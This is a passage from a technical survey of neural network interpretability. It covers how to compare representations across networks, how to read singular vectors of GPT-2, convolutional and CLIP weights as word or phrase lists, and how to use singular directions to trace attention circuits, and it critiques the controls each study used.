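Here $u_i$ is the vector of scores on component $i$ of the first network, scaled to unit length, and $\lambda_i$ is that component's variance. $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same quantities for the second network. Unlike CCA, CKA weights each overlap by the variances, so two networks can score highly even if their low-variance components do not overlap.

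*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the weights of many networks with the same architecture lie close to a shared low-rank subspace, largely regardless of initialisation and training data. This claim needs careful checking for networks with different random initialisations, because reordering a layer's neurons changes the subspace its weights span.

Researchers have more recently tested whether the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recur. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the studies in the table, they retrained only the SAE and left the underlying model unchanged. This measures the stability of the decomposition and is a weaker test than retraining the model. The sources are *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo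 and Belrose, 2025), *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Directions in the dictionary | Share recurring in another SAE |
|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 75% on average |
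| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 | 30% |

The models and matching rules differ, so only the first two rows are closely comparable. They suggest that larger dictionaries are less stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most features recurred in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features varied individually but spanned a similar subspace in each SAE, as happens with principal components whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. This subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in another, so that figure is the baseline for judging the overlap.

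They also compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features, and removed four times as many unstable ones because those were less active. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction of the activations and GPT-2's predictions far more. This is better evidence than the neuron ablations that recurring units matter more, because it roughly controls for activity.

### Recurrence without learning or use

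Units can recur even across networks that have learned nothing. If two untrained linear layers multiply the same inputs by different random, invertible matrices, their activations span the same space, so CCA finds a correlation of exactly 1 for every pair of directions it matches. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar effect in nonlinear networks. Inputs that resemble each other tend to have similar activations even in random networks, which makes the networks look alike. After a correction for similarity among the inputs, two random networks had a much lower similarity score than a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

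The data's main directions can recur in any model, and training can strengthen this effect. Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent in a linear model converges first along the input directions with the most variance. A recurring direction may be an uninterpretable mixture in every network, and the output may not depend on it in any of them. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help identify directions that recur only because of the data and the architecture.

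Ranking neurons by recurrence can also miss the only neuron that the output depends on. In the earlier three-neuron layer, the output is B minus C. A second network could compute the same output with its own copy of A, a neuron for the sum $(B+C)/\sqrt2$ and a neuron for the difference $(B-C)/\sqrt2$.

| Neuron in the second network | Best correlation with a neuron in the first | Needed for the output? |
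|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 1.00 | No |
| Sum of B and C | 0.97 | No |
| Difference between B and C | 0.22 | Yes |

Maximum and minimum correlation both rank the difference neuron last, even though the output depends only on that neuron. SVCCA also misses it, because its 99% cut-off discards the third component. Regression can predict the difference neuron perfectly from B and C, but it also predicts the other two neurons perfectly, so all three tie.

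## Singular vectors of weight matrices read as word lists

Researchers can decompose a single model's weights without running any data through it. In a language model, many of the singular vectors lie in the same space from which the model computes its next word, so multiplying a vector by the matrix used for that computation gives a ranked list of words. Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI safety company Conjecture, did this for GPT-2 in 2022 and judged that most of the lists had a recognisable theme.

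### How a matrix becomes a list of words

GPT-2 is a transformer that keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each position in a text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and its residual stream vector has 1,024 entries. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has 16 attention heads, and each head computes weights $A_{ij}$ that determine how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. A separate pair of matrices determines what it takes. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the residual stream to 64 numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands them to 1,024 again. Both steps are linear, so they combine into a single value-output matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The head then adds

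$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$.

The MLP works on one position at a time and adds $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}} x)$, with 4,096 neurons between its two matrices. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. This score is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. (These formulas leave out some normalisation steps.)

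Millidge and Black took the SVD of each $W_{OV}$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ and kept the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. For $W_{\text{in}}$ these are the directions it reads from, and for $W_{\text{out}}$ the directions it writes to. They multiplied each vector $u$ by $W_U$ and listed the tokens with the highest values. The value for token $t$ is $w_t^\top u$, where $w_t$ is the token's row of $W_U$. This is how much the token's logit would rise if a layer added one unit of $u$ and no later step altered it.

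*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists their main limitation as the assumption that intermediate states use the same space as the output vocabulary. This assumption is less justified for directions that a matrix reads, because $W_U$ describes what the model writes. In GPT-2, however, the same matrix also converts input tokens into vectors, so the list for a read direction shows which input tokens best match that direction.

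In layer 22, head 10 produced lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The lists from head 3 in the same layer had less in common, with themes that included fire, water, hunting and the undead. Millidge and Black read both ends of each vector because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The opposite end of the fire vector listed words for ice. The first vector usually had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other, rather than a theme. The method worked much less well on the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights.

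### Labelling by hand and with GPT-3

To measure how many lists were readable, Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 singular vectors of each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium, 960 in total. They accepted a vector if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected vectors with several themes. The labelling took about six hours, or roughly 20 seconds per list.

They then automated the procedure with GPT-3, an early large language model. The first prompt contained a list of tokens and a few worked examples, and GPT-3 output either a theme or a statement that there was none. They used a second prompt to check whether the proposed theme was correct, and counted a vector as interpretable only if it passed both steps.

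| | Labels by hand | Labels by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| MLP matrices | Input | Input and output |
| Vectors per matrix | First 40 | First 30 |
| Trend from early to late layers | Rising | Rising, from about 40–50% to 80–90% |
| Trend from first to last vector | Low, then high, then falling | Flat at about 70–80% |

In the last row, the hand labels and GPT-3 disagree, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. According to the hand labels, the first vector is hard to interpret and later ones become less readable again, but GPT-3 found a theme about equally often at every rank.

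Part of the disagreement may come from GPT-3's instructions. One worked example listed 15 very common words and punctuation marks, and its sample answer said that most were prepositions, though only five are. More importantly, the example taught GPT-3 to count a list of frequent tokens as having a theme, while such lists, which are typical of the first vector, were rejected in the hand labeling. This doesn't explain the disagreement at later ranks, but GPT-3's tendency to invent themes might, since Millidge and Black report that their second prompt only partly corrected it.

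A readable list can also describe its vector poorly, as the largest entries can in the spending data of French families. Millidge and Black converted a vector's top tokens back into a direction and compared it with the original. The cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so the reconstructed direction accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. They don't know why the similarity was so low.

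### Removing the fire vector

A singular vector is easy to delete from the weights:

$$W_{OV}' = W_{OV} - \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

Millidge and Black deleted the fire vector from layer 22, head 3, and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted the head's other vectors. Deleting the ice vector raised the log-probability of "fire". But removing one vector from one head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many parts of the network contribute to the same prediction.

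Much of this specificity follows from the choice of vector. If $\bar x$ is the attention-weighted average of the residual stream that the head receives, the deletion changes the logit of token $t$ directly by

$$-\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top \bar x)\,(w_t^\top u_k).$$

The last factor is the token's score on the word list. It is large for "fire" on the fire vector because the vector was named after its high-scoring tokens. The experiment adds evidence that the head was using this direction on the prompt, so that $v_k^\top \bar x$ was not close to zero, and that the few remaining computations did not cancel the effect. One reader asked about removing all the readable vectors, or all the unreadable ones. This would better test whether readability and importance are correlated.

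The fire vector is near the end of the model, where a word list should predict the effect best. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured how well word lists predict effects at every depth in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024. They applied the SVD to blocks of columns instead of whole matrices, added each resulting write direction to the residual stream, and compared the changes in the logits with the direction's projection onto the vocabulary. For MLP directions, the average rank correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.07 in the first six layers and from 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18–24, and it was 0.91 in the final layer.

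A direction in an early layer can therefore have a clear word list that is almost no guide to the direction's effect on the output. Conversely, the early-layer vectors that Millidge and Black found unreadable may carry information that later layers use but the output vocabulary cannot express.

### Close singular values and limited rank

Another reader objected that the singular vectors might be arbitrary. Millidge and Black had plotted the singular values of one value-output matrix, and nearly all appeared to be about 10 or about 0. With near ties like these, only the space spanned by the vectors that share a value would be well defined.

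One of the two replied that the plot was misleading. A value-output matrix in GPT-2 medium has rank 64, so all singular values after the 64th are effectively zero, and on a logarithmic axis this drop made the first 64 look alike. When replotted without the zeros, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

The reply addresses the claim that the singular values are equal but doesn't settle how stable the vectors are. Stability depends on the absolute gap between neighboring values. If the values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4% smaller than the one before, so the gap shrinks from about 0.44 at the top to 0.03 at the bottom. The weights of a finished model are known exactly, so repeating the SVD gives the same vectors. But a little more training could leave the first few vectors nearly unchanged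 while thoroughly mixing the last ones.

A separate objection concerns superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. The SVD returns at most as many vectors as the matrix's rank, which is 64 for a value-output matrix and 1,024 for an MLP matrix, and it forces them to be orthogonal. If the model uses ten thousand directions that overlap slightly, the SVD can't recover them. Reading both ends of each vector doubles the number of lists, but the two ends can't be active at once, so this suits opposed topics such as fire and ice better than topics that often appear together.

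Other methods drop the constraint. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* starts from one neuron's weight vector and rotates it until a few tokens stand out sharply, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then repeats the search to find more directions. Because the search favors sharply peaked lists, a readable list is weaker evidence than one from the SVD, which does not use the vocabulary to choose its vectors.

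### Why random matrices are a weak control

Millidge and Black applied the same procedure to random Gaussian matrices and saw no themes, so an arbitrary direction probably doesn't produce a readable list. They don't report running those lists through GPT-3, so the false-positive rate behind the automated figure of 70–80% is unmeasured. False positives are a real risk, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a similar problem with later scoring methods.

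Even with blind raters, a Gaussian matrix would be a weak control because it replaces both the trained matrix's singular vectors and the subspace they span. Head 10 in layer 22 can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional space, and its lists are nearly all about writing and media. Perhaps any direction in that subspace would produce words about media. The head would then have a theme, but its singular vectors would describe it no better than other axes in that subspace.

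A stronger control keeps the subspace and changes only the axes. Given the first $r$ singular vectors, the experimenter draws a random $r \times r$ orthogonal matrix $R$ and forms

$$\tilde u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{r} R_{ik}\, u_k.$$

The new vectors are also orthogonal and span the same space. Blinded raters, human or automated, would then judge lists from both sets. If the rotated lists were just as readable, the SVD would have found a meaningful subspace but no meaningful vectors within it. The experiment would also test the objection about close singular values, because vectors with nearly equal singular values mix through this kind of rotation.

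The choice of $r$ matters because an MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has nearly full rank. Rotating all 1,024 vectors would give random directions in the whole residual stream, much like the Gaussian control. Rotating only the first 30 avoids this. Each new vector would then have an average squared overlap of 1/30 with each original, enough to blend 30 separate themes if the themes belong to individual singular vectors. *Network Dissection* used a similar control, randomly rotating the neuron axes.

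Testing the labels on text would also help. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats both ends of the top three singular vectors of each query, key, value and output matrix as separate features. A labelling model writes an explanation of each feature from the 16 text examples, out of five million tokens, that activate the feature most. The scoring step uses 8 activating examples and 20 random ones that don't activate the feature. An explanation must therefore predict when the feature activates in context, which a theme for a word list need not do. Applying this test to rotated vectors as well would give a much better comparison than the one with Gaussian matrices.

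### The unembedding's own singular vectors

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies the SVD to the unembedding matrix itself in three newer models. Each left singular vector has one entry per token, so the word list is a ranking by loadings in the original sense, with tokens as the variables. Miyashita lists the 20 tokens with the highest loadings on each of the first 30 vectors and computes the average cosine similarity between pairs of their rows in the matrix.

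| Model | Average similarity over 30 vectors | Highest similarity | Tokens on the most similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 0.30 | Punctuation and common function words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.88 | English spellings from before the 19th century |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.25 | 0.64–0.66 | Korean characters |

Similarity scores do not reliably show whether a list has a clear theme. One Gemma vector lists adverbs such as "ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably", which form a coherent group but score only 0.28. The Korean characters score more than twice as high, although they share a script rather than a meaning. Random sets of tokens would provide a baseline for these scores. This would be particularly useful in Gemma and Qwen, where the first singular value is 3.8 and 5.9 times the second, respectively, which may make many rows similar to one another.

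Miyashita infers from the old spellings that Gemma's training data contain many historical documents. The spellings may instead stand out because they are rare. They appear on Gemma's first singular vector, and in GPT-2 the first vector separated frequent tokens from rare ones.

For the second singular vector, the word list contains brackets in Qwen's base model and words from several languages in the instruction-tuned version. Miyashita concludes that the tuning reassigned the vector, but the list could also have changed for two other reasons. The published code takes only the highest positive loadings, so a sign flip would replace the entire list without any change in the model. Qwen's singular values also fall by only about 2.6% per step between the second and the twentieth, so small changes in the weights could mix their vectors. Comparing both ends of each vector, and the subspaces that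 neighboring vectors span, would distinguish these explanations.

Miyashita also uses a weighted loading score to look for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that were rare in training and make a model behave erratically:

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_k \sigma_k\, |u_{tk}|.$$

Here $u_{tk}$ is the loading of token $t$ on vector $k$. In GPT-OSS-120B, 4.9% of tokens score more than two standard deviations below the average. They include reserved entries, Chinese gambling spam and one well-known glitch token. The score is the sum of the absolute values of $\sigma_k u_{tk}$, which are the coordinates of the token's row in the basis of right singular vectors, so any row with a small enough norm scores low. Ranking tokens by row norm, which requires no SVD, might find the same ones. Miyashita leaves a full comparison with other detectors to future work.

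### Convolutional filters without a vocabulary

Image classifiers have no vocabulary to project onto, but SVD can be applied to their weights in much the same way. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) flattens each filter of a convolutional layer into a row and stacks the rows into a matrix. The matrix's right singular vectors are patterns in a small patch of the layer's input, and its left singular vectors give each output channel a loading.

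A convolution also has a much larger matrix, which repeats every filter at every position in the image. For the second layer of VGG-16, the smaller matrix has 64 singular values and the larger has about 3.2 million. Praggastis and colleagues prefer the smaller one, partly because a quality measure computed from its singular values better predicts the test accuracy of several networks.

To interpret the vectors, they project each patch of an image onto $v_k$, multiply by $\sigma_k$ and average over the patches. They call a vector significant for a class if this average exceeds a threshold in a large majority of the class's images, typically 75%. They then look at typical images and at synthetic images optimised to match the significant vectors. In a small network for handwritten digits, some vectors were significant for several digits and others for only one. They acknowledge that the average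 is a coarse summary, because averaging can hide a strong response in one part of an image.

Brown, a co-author of the study, later compared its results with those for GPT-2. In both, the top singular vector was less interpretable than the others. In VGG-16 it tended to respond to fur or hair, which many ImageNet classes share. He also found singular vectors "at times more interpretable" than neurons, but this was an impression rather than a count. It is less clear why singular vectors should be the right units in convolutional networks than in transformers, because a transformer layer writes linearly to its residual stream, whereas most convolutional layers pass their output through a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately.

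### Phrases for the heads of an image model

CLIP combines an image network and a text network, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. A researcher can therefore compare a direction in the image network with any phrase. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the value-output matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP model, using a method called SITH that needs no images. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head's matrix has rank 64, which gives 4,096 singular vectors that write to the residual stream.

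Gentile and colleagues express each vector as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large concept dictionary, instead of listing the nearest phrases. They first pick the phrase closest to the vector and subtract the part it explains. They choose each further phrase by how well it matches the remainder and how similar it is to the phrases already chosen, and refit the weights, which can't be negative. In layer 23, the first vector of head 8 became a sum of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases. Another head's first vector became a sum of phrases about winter.

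They compared this with a plain list of the nearest phrases, the counterpart of the GPT-2 word lists. A language model rated the plain lists as highly coherent, but sums of their phrases reconstructed the vectors poorly, and adding more phrases barely helped. Phrases chosen only for reconstruction reconstructed the vectors better but were less coherent. SITH lies between the two. Its coherence ratings are hard to use as evidence about the vectors because the method itself favours similar phrases. Replacing all the singular vectors in the last layer with their imperfect reconstructions hardly changed classification accuracy, which is better evidence.

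The strongest causal evidence comes from Waterbirds, a test in which birds often appear against the wrong background, such as a water bird on land. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds, then set the corresponding singular values to zero. The "worst group" in the table is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

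| Version of the model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors removed by SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control matches the number of singular values but not necessarily their size. Even so, a larger random change would probably lower accuracy further rather than raise it by nine points, so the labels must contain information about what the vectors do. But most of the gain doesn't require singular vectors. An earlier method, TextSpan, labels whole heads from their activations on images, and removing the background heads it identifies gives nearly the same result.

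Other edits had much smaller effects. Scaling singular values according to their relevance to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three image datasets, while random scaling lowered it slightly. Removing vectors for nudity and violence was meant to make the model retrieve safe content even for unsafe queries. The rate of correct retrieval in the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images. A CLIP model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Either the language model missed many of the relevant vectors, or other parts of the network carry the same information, as with the fire vector in GPT-2.

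Gentile and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of flowers, pets and birds, and found that the spaces spanned by the write vectors changed very little. This is evidence that the spaces are stable, but fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so comparing two CLIP models trained from different random starts would be a harder test. The individual vectors could also have rotated within a space that barely changed.

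## Singular directions as parts of circuits

A word list shows which tokens a singular direction would promote if the model used it. To find out which directions a model uses, researchers choose a narrow task and look for the parts of the network that carry it out. They call these parts and the connections between them a circuit.

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one.

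In 2022, Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and a residual stream with 768 entries. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads receive this signal and reduce how much the name mover heads attend to "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

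The units of that circuit are whole heads. Each head has 64 singular directions in its value-output matrix and 64 in its query-key matrix, so later studies examined whether only a few of these directions account for the head's role in the circuit.

### Another way to split the same matrix

The rotation control proposed for the word lists also works for circuits, because the SVD is not the only way to split a matrix into simple pieces. For any orthogonal matrix $R$,

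$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top = \sum_k \tilde u_k z_k^\top, \qquad \tilde u_k = \sum_j R_{jk}\,u_j, \quad z_k = \sum_j R_{jk}\,\sigma_j v_j.$$

Both sums reproduce $M$ exactly. In the second, the write directions $\tilde u_k$ are still orthogonal, but the read directions $z_k$ generally are not. Only the SVD makes both sets orthogonal, but training need not produce a computation organised around that geometric property.

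The experimenter can choose a random $R$ and apply the same selection procedure to the rotated pieces. If a task needs far fewer singular pieces than rotated ones, the singular vectors fit the computation better than arbitrary axes do.

### Channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the channels through which one head influences another. A head's query-key matrix $\Omega$ determines how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$, through the attention score $x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j$. An earlier head can change this score by writing to $x_i$. An existing measure, the composition score, estimates from the weights alone how strongly one matrix reads what another writes. It was too noisy to use for whole heads, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones.

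Merullo and colleagues therefore split the earlier head's value-output matrix into its singular components and scored each one separately. The singular value cancels, which leaves

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{\lVert \Omega^\top u_k \rVert}{\lVert \Omega \rVert},$$

where $u_k$ is the component's write direction and $\lVert\Omega\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head when paired with name mover 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component.

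The main controls in this study were random heads and other components of the same heads, not rotated directions, but the effect of rotation can be roughly estimated. If head 9.9 reads only one direction within the 64-dimensional space that head 8.6 writes to, then after a random rotation the highest of the 64 scores would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. It would reach five standard deviations in only about 1% of rotations, and even less often if head 9.9 reads several directions. This is fairly good evidence that the singular vectors of head 8.6 fit head 9.9 better than arbitrary axes would.

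The channels also affected behaviour. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more head 9.9 attends to the correct name than to the first mention of the other name. Deleting the dominant component of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of one write direction, using 200 prompts. Moving along this direction shifted head 9.9's attention between the first and second names, regardless of which name was correct. The direction therefore encodes a position in the text rather than a particular name. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

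The method found channels of one or two dimensions into the queries and values of later heads, but no such channel in the connection into keys that Merullo and colleagues tested.

### Splitting a single attention score

Composition scores depend only on the weights, so they give the same answer for every prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead split the attention score that a head computes on a particular prompt:

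$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

For each head in GPT-2 small, the sum has 64 terms, some positive and some negative. Franco and Crovella treat the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and keep the rest, which are the largest positive terms. When a head placed more than half of its attention on one token, this rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. It also kept few terms for ordinary text unrelated to IOI.

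A small number of terms is less surprising given that the rule lets negative terms cancel most of the positive ones. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, the rule would keep about four of them when their total was one standard deviation above zero, and about nine when it was two. Franco and Crovella also found that a head tends to use the same terms on all 256 of their IOI prompts. But the prompts come from 15 templates, so a head receives similar inputs each time, and its largest terms would probably recur in any fixed basis.

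Some heads provide better evidence, such as head 4.11, which attends to the previous token and relied mainly on one term. A random rotation would split a single dominant term into 64 positive shares of varying size, and the rule would have to keep nearly all of them. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, used a wide range of terms, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. The singular vectors may therefore suit some heads much better than others.

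To trace the circuit, Franco and Crovella started at three name movers and measured how much each earlier head wrote along the selected directions. They kept the fewest heads that accounted for at least 70% of the total and repeated the procedure from those. The most frequent connections linked 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads that the trace could have reached in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Twenty-one heads drawn at random from all 144 would include about two of the 16, although this comparison favors the trace because it began at three heads already known to be in the circuit.

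A trace that used the full residual stream missed most of the known heads, so filtering the stream helps, but a filter built from rotated directions might help too.

Franco and Crovella next removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the selected directions. Most of these ablations reduced the logit difference, and adding the same part a second time increased it. The interventions barely changed the residual stream, whose cosine similarity before and after was generally above 0.999. As a control, they used an equal number of the later head's singular vectors, drawn at random from those the rule had rejected. This control is weak because the rejected terms add up to zero or less, so one would expect them to matter less in any basis.

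### When singular vectors would match features

Franco and Crovella also suggest why training might align singular vectors with meaningful features. Suppose a head must attend from a feature $x$ to a feature $y$. Among all rank-one matrices of a given norm, $xy^\top$ gives the highest score for that pair. If the head must match several pairs, and the features on each side are orthogonal, the sum of these matrices is already an SVD, with the features as its singular vectors.

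The argument depends on orthogonality more than it may seem. Take two pairs of unit-length features that matter equally, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the two features on each side. The matrix is

$$x_1y_1^\top + x_2y_2^\top = \tfrac12 (x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)^\top + \tfrac12 (x_1-x_2)(y_1-y_2)^\top.$$

The matrix's singular vectors are the sum and the difference of the features, with singular values of 1.1 and 0.9. Neither vector matches a feature, even though the features are almost orthogonal. If one pair mattered twice as much as the other, the mixing would be slight. This is the spectral gap problem again, so singular vectors can identify features only if the features differ enough in strength. Franco and Crovella expect that a feature will more often be spread over a few singular vectors than match a single one.

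A second study, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), defines the problem more strictly. For a head attending to a pair of tokens, the goal is to find the fewest earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the attention would not have occurred if those components had not written to that subspace. The method solves this with singular vectors and can trace the circuit for a single prompt in one run of the model.

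For a single pair of tokens, the score $x_i^\top(\Omega x_j)$ depends on $x_i$ only through its component along $\Omega x_j$. Removing this one direction from $x_i$ sets the score to zero, even if $\Omega$ is random, so a small subspace alone is not evidence about the model. The number of singular vectors the method needs therefore measures how well they fit, and it should be compared with the number needed after a rotation.

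A follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), again builds candidate signals from singular directions, but estimates each signal's contribution with gradients and removes candidates step by step. The resulting circuits are much less noisy, and short descriptions often fit the signals. Trying to describe rotated signals the same way would give a baseline for how often descriptions fit.

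### Learned masks over heads and MLPs

These methods select directions for one connection at a time. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, select them for the whole of GPT-2 small at once. They take the SVD of every head's query-key and value-output matrices and of every MLP's input and output matrices, with the bias terms included. Each direction gets a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its singular value. Training leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

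$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k.$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$. The second term pushes the mask values towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as kept if its final mask value exceeds 0.01.

Besides IOI, they used two other tasks. In Greater-Than, the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first. In Gender Pronoun, it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

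| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not given | Not given | 33% |
| Gender Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 77% | 75% | 86% |

The masked model's result on the pronoun task is close to the original model's. On IOI, it loses nine percentage points of accuracy. Ahmad and colleagues also describe the effect on Greater-Than as minimal, but an exact match of 33% doesn't support this. Many years are valid answers, so the masked model may still be answering correctly with a different year. An accuracy figure would show whether it is. By a rough count, the four kinds of matrix have about 37,000 directions in total, so keeping 8.7% still leaves about 3,200.

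A direction with a low mask may still be used. A low mask removes a direction only in the query-key matrices. In the value-output and MLP matrices, it replaces the direction's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different answer, so everything the two prompts share stays in the model. For example, one direction in head 11.7 has a word list of feminine pronouns and a large singular value, but its mask is almost zero. Its average activation is 0.755 for masculine prompts and 0.774 for feminine ones, so swapping in the corrupted value changes little, even though the direction may contribute to every prediction.

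### What the masks show about singular vectors

A successful mask shows that the kept directions are enough together, but not that each one is a unit. If a mask keeps $r$ directions of a matrix in full, the reduced matrix is a sum of $r$ pieces, and rotating those pieces among themselves leaves the sum unchanged. The masked model would behave identically, so its accuracy is evidence only of low dimension, and not evidence for the singular vectors over any rotated set.

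Rotating the whole basis before training the masks would be a stricter test, but Ahmad and colleagues do not report doing this. They state that their masks give a much lower KL divergence than keeping either the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection of directions, though they give no figures for the random baseline.

A learned mask finds good axes in any basis, so even a large advantage over a random selection would not show that the basis is right. Suppose a task depends on a single direction in a 64-dimensional space, and the analyst uses meaningless, randomly rotated axes. Six axes chosen at random would account for 9% of that direction's squared length on average, but the best six would account for about 40%.

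Ahmad and colleagues also label individual directions by the tokens they respond to. In the query-key matrix of head 9.6, direction 7 clearly separates names, which score 3.5 on average, from action words such as "went", which average −4.4. They describe direction 28 as a signal for important entities, but this label fits poorly. In their example, the first mention of "Kevin" scores 5.2, but the second scores only 2.1, less than the 2.9 to 3.9 for "and". A direction in head 10.0 supposedly favours the indirect object, but it does so in only 54–59% of cases, little better than guessing between two names.

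The names are also poor predictors of the masks. In the Greater-Than task, direction 26 of head 9.1 gives its highest score to the year that matters in 91% of prompts, but its mask is almost zero. Direction 32 does so in only 73% of prompts but has a mask of 1. This may be because several directions do the same job, so training can drop some of them.

### Reversing a pronoun

For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues tested whether changing the directions' activations affects the model's predictions. They chose value-output directions whose word lists contain gendered pronouns and whose activations differ between masculine and feminine prompts. They replaced these activations with the average for the opposite gender, multiplied the resulting change by a strength factor, and added it to the residual stream after the last layer. The table gives the logit of the correct pronoun minus that of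 the opposite one, and the share of the model's correct predictions that the change reversed.

| Strength | Logit difference, "he" prompts | Reversed, "he" prompts | Logit difference, "she" prompts | Reversed, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

The row for a strength of 1 is the most informative because it uses activations that occur in the model. At this strength, the chosen directions reverse the prediction for most masculine prompts but very few feminine ones. The claim of perfect control depends on amplifying the change. The word lists almost guarantee success at high strength, since adding enough of any direction that raises "she" relative to "he" will eventually reverse the prediction. Rotated directions with the same projection onto the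 two pronouns would work equally well.

### Detector-effector units and direct effects

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) applies the SVD to the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 family. It calls each singular component a detector-effector unit, where the detector is the input singular vector and the effector is the output singular vector. The paper's Subspace Contribution Analysis measures each unit's direct causal contribution to a prediction.

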